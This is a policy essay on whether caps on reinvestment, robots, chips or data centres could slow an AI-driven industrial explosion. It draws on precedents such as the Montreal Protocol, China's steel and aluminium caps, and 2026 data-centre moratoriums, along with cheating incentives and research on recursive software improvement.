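The United States limited domestic investment during the Second World War. In April 1942, Order L-41 banned most new building without a permit if it cost more than $500 for a house or $5,000 for a shop or factory. The government had already stopped civilian car production, which fell from about 3.8 million in 1941 to 139 in 1943. Officials also allocated steel, copper and aluminium, so builders who ignored the ban could get few materials. Industry as a whole still grew very fast, because the limits were meant to free materials and workers for making weapons.

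Britain kept building licences until 1954. For more than a decade after the war, firms also needed the Treasury's consent to sell more than a set amount of shares or bonds in a year (£50,000 at first). The government wanted scarce materials to go to exports and housing. It could delay a particular factory but had trouble controlling total investment. In late 1947, after a currency crisis, ministers announced deep cuts in investment for 1948. Investment rose that year anyway, partly because so many projects were already under way.

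The control on share issues restricted the money a firm could raise from outside but left it free to spend its own profits, which is almost the opposite of a reinvestment cap. Established companies could therefore expand using their profits, while newer ones had to ask permission to raise money. A similar rule today would hold back OpenAI, which relies on investors, far more than Microsoft, which can draw on its earnings.

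### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Governments first agreed to freeze production at its 1986 level and then halve it. They tightened the schedule as substitutes appeared, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by January 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. The protocol also limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not close its own plants and import the gas instead.

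In the United States, manufacturers received tradable allowances based on their 1986 output. Congress added a tax so that producers would not keep all the gains from scarcity. The tax rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. Members of the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries' costs.

Production and use of the controlled chemicals have fallen by about 99%. No other limit described here has worked as well, but the conditions were unusually good. A few companies made most of them. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market and could expect to sell the replacements.

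Even so, scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples later showed that roughly half the increase came from eastern China, where foam makers were buying the gas illegally. The authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists caught this because CFCs spread through the atmosphere and can be measured thousands of kilometres away, whereas a hidden robot workshop would leave no such trace.

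### Steel, aluminium and humanoid robots in China

China's government has tried several times to curb excess industrial capacity. In 2016 it set out to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of yearly steelmaking capacity within five years, and it reached the upper figure two years early. Steel output still rose, from about 810 million tonnes in 2016 to 1,065 million in 2020. Some of that increase only replaced unrecorded output from small illegal furnaces, which officials had also shut. But the surviving mills were also running closer to full capacity. A reinvestment cap would have the same loophole, because owners could raise output by running existing plants for longer hours.

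The limit on aluminium has lasted better. Since 2017, China has capped smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year, and a company that wants a new smelter has to close an old one or buy the right to its capacity. Smelters are hard to hide, since one that makes a million tonnes a year draws about 1.6 gigawatts of electricity. Output rose from 32 million tonnes in 2017 to 44 million in 2024 as companies used up the room under the cap. Some then went to Indonesia to build more smelters.

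A newer campaign targets what officials call "involution", meaning price wars that leave nobody with a profit. It has concentrated on solar panels, batteries and electric cars. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, extended the warning to humanoid robots. It counted more than 150 manufacturers, many selling similar products, and cited the risk of a bubble.

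The agency set no quota, and the warning has not visibly slowed production. UBTECH opened its Liuzhou plant ten months later. Beijing seems to want fewer and stronger robot makers, which may well produce more robots in total. But if the campaign left only a handful of large firms, a later cap would be much easier to enforce.

### Data centres in Singapore and Ireland

Governments already restrict data centres, one part of AI's physical growth, usually because of their electricity use. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, when data centres used about 7% of its electricity. In 2022 it replaced the pause with a competition that favoured efficient designs and offered a fixed number of megawatts. Four bids won about 80 megawatts in 2023, and the government has since promised at least 300 more.

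Singapore can easily enforce its restriction on data centres because it is small and the state controls most of the land. But developers moved across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, where capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2024. That is several times what Singapore awarded in its first round, so the restriction probably displaced much more construction than it prevented.

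Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators in 2021 to favour data centres that could generate their own power and were outside congested areas. In practice, this closed Dublin to new applicants for years. Data centres' share of Irish electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because sites with earlier contracts kept adding servers. Some developers applied for gas connections so they could run their own generators. Since December 2025, new large sites have had to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

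### American moratoriums in 2025 and 2026

American states used to compete for data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Tim Bernard (2026) reports that about 32% of the earlier data-centre bills he reviewed would have created or increased incentives, compared with 11% in the 2026 legislative sessions.

**New York** introduced the first statewide pause on permits for large data centres on July 14, 2026. For up to a year, the state will not process incomplete applications for environmental permits from data centres that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists data centres used mainly for manufacturing among the exemptions, which might cover one that ran robot factories. The pause also doesn't apply to smaller sites. One operator is going ahead with a 15-megawatt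 expansion because its whole site stays under 50 megawatts, according to Rockland County Business Journal (2026), although the local planning board has ordered a fuller environmental review.

By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid (Linklaters, 2026), but the state had not yet attracted the largest sites (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). The legislature passed a stricter bill in June, and it was on its way to the governor at the start of December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

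**Texas**'s grid operator was considering requests to connect about 474 gigawatts of demand, over five times the state's record and roughly 90% of it for data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals of new grid connections until officials had audited the projects. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, and by then the audit covered power, water, tax breaks and ownership (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

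The pause did not fully stop permitting. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The environmental agency then suspended permits that had gone through and switched off its automated filing system, so staff had to review applications on paper. Grid regulators let the operator keep processing large projects during the audit (Pillsbury, 2026).

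Abbott lost re-election on November 3, and the agency resumed issuing permits less than two weeks later. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that 93% of 465 projects answered the questions about their effects on communities, and that the full findings are due on December 10. This response is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to report planned capacity, though these companies had to complete the audit to get a grid connection.

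Texas developers can also avoid the grid by building their own power plants. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (2026), tighter rules for large customers had already pushed some developers towards this earlier in the year, and data centres would directly use nearly half the gas-fired capacity proposed in the state.

**Cities and counties** have gone further than most states. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, usually while it wrote standards (Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*). Many of these pauses are legally weak. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after developers sued (FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*). In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 250 data centres, the county attorney advised that moratoriums are unlawful in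 the state except in narrow circumstances (Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026)). The board still voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline published alongside Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

**In Congress**, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop all construction and expansion of data centres until Congress passes wider AI legislation. Nearly every other American measure is about electricity bills, water, pollution or noise, but Sanders presented this bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The House version went to committee in June, and LegiScan lists no later action (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium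 Act*, 2026). The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass either chamber (WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

There is no sign yet that any of this has slowed the overall build-out. New York's order halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). The four largest technology companies expect to spend more than 70 times that on capital in 2026 alone. But the pauses are only months old, and this year's spending mostly reflects sites approved earlier. It is not yet clear whether the blocked projects will move to other states, as Singapore's moved to Johor.

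### Why some limits held

The next table shows how each limit fared on four conditions that seem to have mattered. The last two rows show the same for the machines an AI-run economy would need.

| Limit | Few producers? | Easy to see? | Profitable substitute? | Shared interest? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Yes, except exact size | Cruisers, for the shipyards | Yes, until Japan wanted equality | For 14 years |
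| British investment | No | Partly | No | Weak | For single projects, but not the total |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some cheating |
| Chinese steel | No | Large mills only | No | Weak | Capacity fell but output rose |
| Chinese aluminium | Fairly few | Yes | No | Yes, through higher prices | Inside China |
| Singapore's data centres | Yes | Yes | Sites in Johor | No | Inside Singapore |
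| *Advanced AI chips* | Yes | In large data centres | No | Disputed | No global limit exists |
| *Robots* | No | No | No | Disputed | No limit exists |

Chips meet the first two conditions about as well as battleships did, but robots meet neither. A limit on robots would probably turn out like China's steel campaign, in which officials closed the plants they knew about while output rose elsewhere.

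DuPont could obey the Montreal Protocol and still make money from refrigerants by selling substitutes, but a company barred from building more robot factories would have nothing comparable to switch to. A cap on the share of output reinvested would be slightly easier for the company to accept than a cap on the number of robots, since it could keep making robots and sell them to households. But it would still lose the growth it could have had by keeping them.

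Speed is a further difficulty, because none of these industries could double in about a year by reinvesting its own output. A battleship cannot build another battleship, so a navy that built one over its limit gained only that ship. Rich countries took a little over eight years to end CFC production after signing the protocol, and an industry that doubled every year would grow about 300-fold in that time. Chinese smelters took seven years to reach the aluminium cap, but would have reached it in about five months if they had doubled production every year. Among these precedents, only the Washington conference agreed on an international limit in as little as twelve weeks, and only five governments had to sign its treaty.

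## Who would gain from a limit, and would they keep to it?

Japan withdrew from the naval treaties once its leaders decided that the limits kept it behind the United States. Governments under a cap on reinvestment would have the same fear and less time to think about it, because an economy that held back alone could fall far behind within a few years.

### The arithmetic of being outgrown

Binder gives a simple example in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. Two countries start with equal output, and each could grow at 0.8 a year if it reinvested everything. One does. The other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After *t* years the first is larger by a factor of

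e^(0.8*t*) / e^(0.4*t*) = e^(0.4*t*)

| Output, as a multiple of the starting level | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | 5.0 | 24.5 |
| Reinvests half | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Ratio between them | 2.2 | 5.0 |

The country that limits itself still increases its output fivefold in four years, and its people consume half of that output. But if the rival then put half its own output into weapons, it would spend two and a half times the cautious country's entire output on them. Starting ahead gives little protection, since a cautious country that began twice as large as its rival would lose its lead in 21 months.

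Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Economies have historically doubled about every 30 years, so the larger economy may resemble what the smaller one would become 30 years later. That comparison seems to overstate the advantage of a country that has only built more of the same factories.

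The gap could also open faster than in Binder's example. In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before experience and better technology double its growth rate. If that took three doublings, and neither country learned from the other, the faster one would be almost four times as large after two years.

But few countries would reinvest everything. With the discount rate and *η* that Binder uses to illustrate how much people would choose to save, the uncapped country would reinvest 58% and be only about 30% larger after four years. The risk to a country that caps itself alone is therefore modest if its rival wants to consume its own wealth, but very large if the rival wants to dominate.

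### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Davidson's Forethought essay on this question assumes that growth keeps speeding up as an economy gets larger. In the simplest version of this model, a country that starts with twice its rival's output has three times as much once its own output has doubled, and 11 times as much once its own output has grown tenfold.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To stay ahead of such a bloc, a leader would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be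 expensive, but an economy that doubled every year could soon make up the loss.

Davidson is more convinced by another objection, that technology spreads. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An American AI system might direct workers building robots in a German factory, and the robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it worked hard to stop this spread. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition led by the United States that extends today's controls on chip exports.

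A commenter on Forethought's post replies that secrets will leak much less once AI systems have replaced the human researchers who know them. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The claim about leaks is more plausible for software than for robots, since anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

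*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the same contest between a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Sytsma ran it thousands of times with very different assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower tended to catch up. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded. In Binder's example, reaching that ratio would take eleven and a half years.

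These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose to test, so they are not probabilities, and the causes of the gaps are more informative. AI that speeds up its own improvement was present in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap. In nearly all the others, the gap came from leaders spending their extra income on more hardware. Reinvestment may also have contributed in the 96%, but a cap on physical growth would not limit the software feedback loop, so a country afraid of being outgrown would want limits on both.

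A single company would have to grow far faster. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 a year, growing 400-fold would take seven and a half years, and its government would surely have stepped in by then.

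### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. One possible advantage is that a government that does not face elections can hold down consumption for longer. It can also override the kind of local opposition that has led American counties to pause data centres. If such a state reinvested 80% of its output and a democracy of equal initial size reinvested 50%, with the same maximum rate of 0.8, the authoritarian economy would be 1.6 times as large as the democratic one after two years and 2.6 times as large after four.

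China is the obvious candidate. Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, warned that China's manufacturing base could outproduce America's in a long war. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) lists electric vehicles, clean energy and commercial drones among the industries where Chinese firms are globally competitive or dominant, and says these firms are quickly closing the gap in industrial robots. Binder has no reliable Chinese data but expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than that of rich countries, because its industry relies more on labour.

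All this shows that China is very good at manufacturing. It is weaker evidence that authoritarian rule is the reason, since democratic Japan also invested heavily during its postwar boom. Beijing's authoritarian powers could help it enforce a limit at home, as it did with aluminium smelters, but foreign governments would still have to trust that it wanted to enforce one.

### Who would resist a limit?

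Owners of automated factories would have the most to lose from a limit. If a robot pays for itself in weeks, every month of delay is expensive. A firm that held back while its competitors did not would shrink relative to them, just as the cautious country does. Binder thinks individuals who compete for position would feel the same pressure.

Armies would want the factories too. Binder points out that war planners paid for input-output tables to find out how quickly industry could switch to making arms. An automated economy would need no workers to build weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country with enough raw materials could outgun a populous one. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival.

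Governments have always depended on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Automated industry could supply the revenue and weapons instead, which might tempt finance ministries to exceed a limit. Binder compares such governments to oil states, whose rulers can often ignore their people. Some governments would welcome that independence, so citizens have good reason to want a say over automation while the state still needs them.

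Places that want the investment would gain from a limit elsewhere. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. The same would happen between countries. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the machines. The temptation to do so would grow with the profits, and Binder thinks some country would give in.

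This is the best argument against relying on restraint, but a small country could take years to matter. Suppose a holdout has 1% of the output of the countries that accept a limit. If it grows at 0.8 a year using only its own resources, while they grow at 0.4, it needs eleven and a half years to catch up. It could catch up much sooner if foreign investors and robot makers moved there. An agreement among the large economies might therefore survive a few small holdouts if it also restricted exports of robots, chips and money to them, but it would not last long if a large economy left.

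### Who would want one?

Households might feel the costs of an industrial boom before its benefits. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity supply would be slow to catch up with demand. A cap would leave more goods and electricity for ordinary buyers. Anger over power bills already contributes to opposition to data centres.

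Workers would be divided. Office workers could lose their jobs to software whether or not anyone capped robots. Manual workers might do well for a while. Binder thinks factories could hire more people during the boom, and Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages might rise unless too many displaced office workers competed for the same jobs. Manual workers, who have the most to fear from robots, could therefore be earning good money building them when a cap would be easiest to introduce.

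The public is uneasy about AI in general. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC found, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result measures support for limiting factories or robots, and voters might change their minds if a limit made them poorer. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, so pressure for a limit may be weakest in some of the places best able to build factories and robots.

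Some manufacturers would gain from a cap on production, because it could prevent the bubble that China's planners fear in humanoid robots without any firm having to cut back alone. Established firms would do best if they received permits free. At Plan A's predicted price of $200,000 per permit, a company given a tenth of the 80 million American robot permits would own an asset worth $1.6 trillion, and it would lobby hard to keep the cap and exclude new competitors.

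Selling the permits would give the treasury and anyone who receives a dividend a stake in the system, but not necessarily in a strict cap. In the earlier example, permits cost $200,000 each when the cap is 80 million robots, and the price falls by $1,000 for every extra million. Selling 80 million permits raises $16 trillion, while selling 140 million at $140,000 each raises $19.6 trillion. A government that needed money for dividends would therefore have a reason to loosen the cap by 75%.

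Countries with neither leading AI nor much industry may have the strongest interest in a limit, because explosive growth elsewhere would leave them behind. Davidson argues that members of a winning bloc could also be left behind. If 51 of 100 equal players can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. Players who fear this might prefer a rule that stops any player from outgrowing the rest. He thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could overcome that fear, and a single country could forbid its regions to break away.

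### What AI companies say they want

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They are particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

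The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they are concerned about how the technology is advancing but do not want a pause. Experts told her that no company can credibly slow down alone because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a government-backed system that can check that everyone follows the same rules and enforce them. The signatories made no commitments, so their signatures are weak evidence of what the companies would accept in practice. The statement also concerns AI research, so it is little evidence of their attitude to limits on factories or robots.

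Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, argues that a joint slowdown would help every AI company financially. Business customers are years away from using everything current models can do, so each new round of spending costs more and brings in less. A company that stopped alone would lose its position, but if all stopped together, revenue could catch up. The post proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. Other countries could join and build more to serve their own people. The post concedes that share prices would probably fall, but argues that a managed fall now would be better than a bigger one later.

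The argument fits the accounts of the big technology companies, whose free cash flow has dropped sharply as their capital spending has risen. But not every company would gain from a limit. Nvidia and ASML sell the equipment that the others would stop buying, and a company in fourth place may care more about the chance to overtake its rivals than about a few years of higher profits.

The argument that a joint limit would save companies money also assumes that investment pays badly, whereas the case for an industrial explosion assumes very high returns. If robots start to repay their cost within weeks, companies will no longer save money by holding back. They would gain most from a limit while returns are doubtful, and would be most tempted to break it once automated production took off. An agreement made early would need penalties designed for that later stage.

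### What could a cheat gain before anyone noticed?

An agreement between two rivals is a *repeated game*, in which each side repeatedly decides whether to cooperate, knowing that the other can respond. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year but agree to reinvest only half their output, which limits their growth to 0.4. One secretly starts to reinvest everything. The other notices after *τ* years and does the same, and from then on both grow at 0.8. The cheat's economy remains larger by a factor of e^(0.4*τ*).

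| Time until the other side responds | Lead under an 80% cap | Lead under a 50% cap | Lead under a 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| 6 months | 8% | 22% | 32% |
| 1 year | 17% | 49% | 75% |
| 2 years | 38% | 123% | 206% |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the cheat loses when the agreement collapses. Let *b* be the yearly value of the agreement to each country, including greater safety and more consumption. Let *w* be the yearly value of a lead, per unit of its logarithm, and let Δ*g* be the difference in growth rates. Ignoring discounting, cheating pays if

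*w* × Δ*g* × *τ* > *b*

Suppose the agreement is worth 3 points a year and a lead of about 10% is worth 1 point, so *w* is 10. Under the 50% cap, Δ*g* is 0.4, and the cheat gains 4 points a year for every year the other side takes to respond. This gain equals the value of the agreement at *τ* = 3/4, or nine months. If the cheat expects a response sooner than that, it does better to keep to the agreement. The point values are invented to illustrate the formula. If the gap in growth rates doubled, the other side would have to respond in half the time to deter cheating.

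In many repeated games, patient players cooperate because they care about future losses. Patience matters much less here, because the lead lasts as long as the loss. If governments discount the future at a rate *r*, *τ* in the condition becomes (e^(*rτ*) − 1)/*r*. Even at 50% a year, the break-even delay falls only from nine months to just under eight.

Slow statistics could therefore ruin an agreement. If a country started cheating in January, yearly figures might not show it until September of the following year. In those 21 months, the country could double its size relative to its rival. Quarterly reports published a month later would cut the delay to four months and the lead to 14%. The other side would also need time to agree on what it had seen, and then to shift its own industry from consumer goods to machinery, which could take years.

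A whole economy that stopped consuming would be easy to detect. A country cheating carefully might reinvest 60% instead of 50%, but it would gain only 8% a year on its rival and take almost nine years to reach twice its rival's size. The most worrying case is between these two, where a country openly breaks the limit, disputes the definitions and bets that nobody will want to end the agreement over it.

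Heavier penalties, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips, would help. If they doubled the loss from getting caught to 6 points a year, the limit could still hold despite a delay of 18 months. The penalties would have to come early, however. Sytsma tested the case where a follower acts only after the leader's income has reached five times its own. A moderate package that restricted chips and slowed hardware growth prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of runs with it.

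### Is Plan A a deal both sides would accept?

Plan A relies on the United States and China each being able to destroy the other's new AI chips, which is an unusually heavy penalty. A critic of the AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that either would sign. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic objects that treaties are normally meant to replace this kind of bargaining with agreed procedures, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is. Governments would hesitate to put a large part of their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle ordinary disagreements.

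The critic also thinks the threat would work less well than nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain from a crisis in which both sides lost their chips. The warning signs would be even less clear for a limit on robots, because fast growth in a robot industry looks much like ordinary commercial success.

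The other dispute is whether China would need such a deal. In the scenario, China joins because it is falling behind in AI. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many areas where China is ahead, including industrial and humanoid robots, batteries, power plants and electricity. A confident, rising China may not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid decline.

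One of the scenario's authors replies that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal, so a stronger China would make the United States keener to reach one. He accepts that China might catch up, or might not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, and that either would give less reason to expect it to join. He also invites critics to propose a better way of governing the agreement.

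The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a deal needs both countries to want it at the same time. That is most likely when each fears the other's strength. If the United States stayed ahead in AI and China in manufacturing, Washington might accept limits on computing in return for limits on robots. A Forethought podcast episode also discusses how China pulling ahead in industry could shape a grand bargain. If one country led in both AI and manufacturing, it would have little reason to agree to a limit.

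### Where governments stand

After Xi and Trump met in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted some "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what these would be, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Nothing made public from either meeting mentions a limit on robots, factories, power stations or investment.

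Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30, in a speech that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue the compact when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The proposal does not address physical growth, but independent checks could eventually provide some of the inspectors and records that a limit would need.

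A reinvestment cap would conflict with the G20's existing position. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* reports that all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles" on September 2. Under these non-binding guidelines, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for it, and consider the downsides of delaying new products. A cap would apply to every sector, almost certainly need a new regulator, and deliberately cause delay. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who attended the meeting, urged governments to regulate actual harms, not hypothetical ones. An industrial explosion is still hypothetical, so a government following that advice would not start on a cap until the growth it was meant to slow was already under way.

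## Would slower physical growth make advanced AI safer?

A cap on reinvestment would limit the number of chips, robots, factories and power stations, but AI could still become far more capable if AI systems improved their own software fast enough on existing chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a burst of new technology would raise most of the challenges it discusses even without an industrial explosion. The software improvements may also come before robots are made in large numbers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Factories would then be making only about half a million humanoids a year, on Denain and Rivière's assumptions.

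### Would a fixed stock of chips stop the software loop?

The software feedback loop can fizzle out, because each improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would speed up instead. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms and *C* the capability of AI models. If the number of chips and human researchers stays the same, progress accelerates when

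(effect of *A* on new progress) + (effect of *C* on new progress) × (effect of *A* on *C*) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The first effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because the easy ideas run out. The loop through AI capability has to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. They calculate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research could sustain itself only if each extra point made that research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. On this rough estimate, the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but the gain per point has been rising.

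Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from the amount of work it gets out of each chip (efficiency). In this model, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if

*λη*/*β* > 1 and *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

A 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by *η*% and cuts by *μ*% the share of tasks that only people can do. *β* is how quickly ideas become harder to find, *λ* is how much additional researchers contribute instead of duplicating one another's work, and *σ* is how far progress on one research task can make up for a lack of it on another.

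Fast progress on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. If *σ* is 0.61, Tadepalli's value, and AI could do half the tasks, research could go at most six times as fast as with people alone, however much AI labour there was. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Getting near that limit would take a huge amount of AI labour, which a fixed stock of chips can supply only if they are used more efficiently.

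Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the capability condition and 1.07 for the efficiency condition. A software explosion happened in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. An efficiency value of 1.07 only just meets the condition, and the result would hardly be an explosion, since each doubling of all the research done so far would eventually speed up progress by about 5%. But the 95% range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and at the top of that range, each doubling would nearly triple the pace.

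These figures count only the chips that run AI researchers. The researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and those could run short first. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far research labour can replace computing. In its baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so extra AI researchers could keep progress going. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading AI systems, there was almost no substitution. If the second model is right, a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

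The answer depended on the choice of model, and Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on computing and wages, so the question is still open. Even so, 49% is probably too high because it leaves out this bottleneck.

AI companies could do a lot to settle this question. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency improves would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, and existing estimates of that rate differ tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the rate, the share of advances that AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI. A cap on chips would do little to prevent a software explosion if efficiency improved quickly even with small experiments, but it would be one of the best tools available if progress stalled whenever experiments stopped growing.

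### The loop that a cap would reach

In a different, economic loop, better AI raises output, output pays for more chips and data, and these speed up AI research. A 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek separates this loop from the technological one, in which discoveries help researchers make more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues build on the model and point out that the economic loop could relieve the shortages that hold back the software loop.

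A cap on reinvestment acts mainly on the economic loop, and its effect depends on what it limits. If firms may reinvest half their output, 10% more output still pays for 10% more investment, so the cap lowers investment but doesn't weaken its percentage response to output. A cap on the growth of the chip stock removes that response, because extra output can no longer buy extra chips.

Physical growth also affects research outside AI. The model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises cognitive labour to the power 0.7 and other research inputs, such as laboratories, to the power 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If AI multiplied cognitive labour by 1,000 and laboratories stayed as they were, research effort would rise about 126-fold. If laboratories also grew tenfold, it would rise about 251-fold. A cap that prevented this laboratory growth would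 therefore halve research effort but still leave it far above its starting level. The cap would have a larger effect if some experiments were indispensable, which this formula does not allow for.

### Limits on research computing

A government worried about the software loop could limit how much computing AI companies use for research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. If a company used that share to make AI more capable, the published results would help its competitors.

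Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours a milder rule under which companies would use 80% of their computing to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks the leading companies now use perhaps half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by roughly 25 to 50%.

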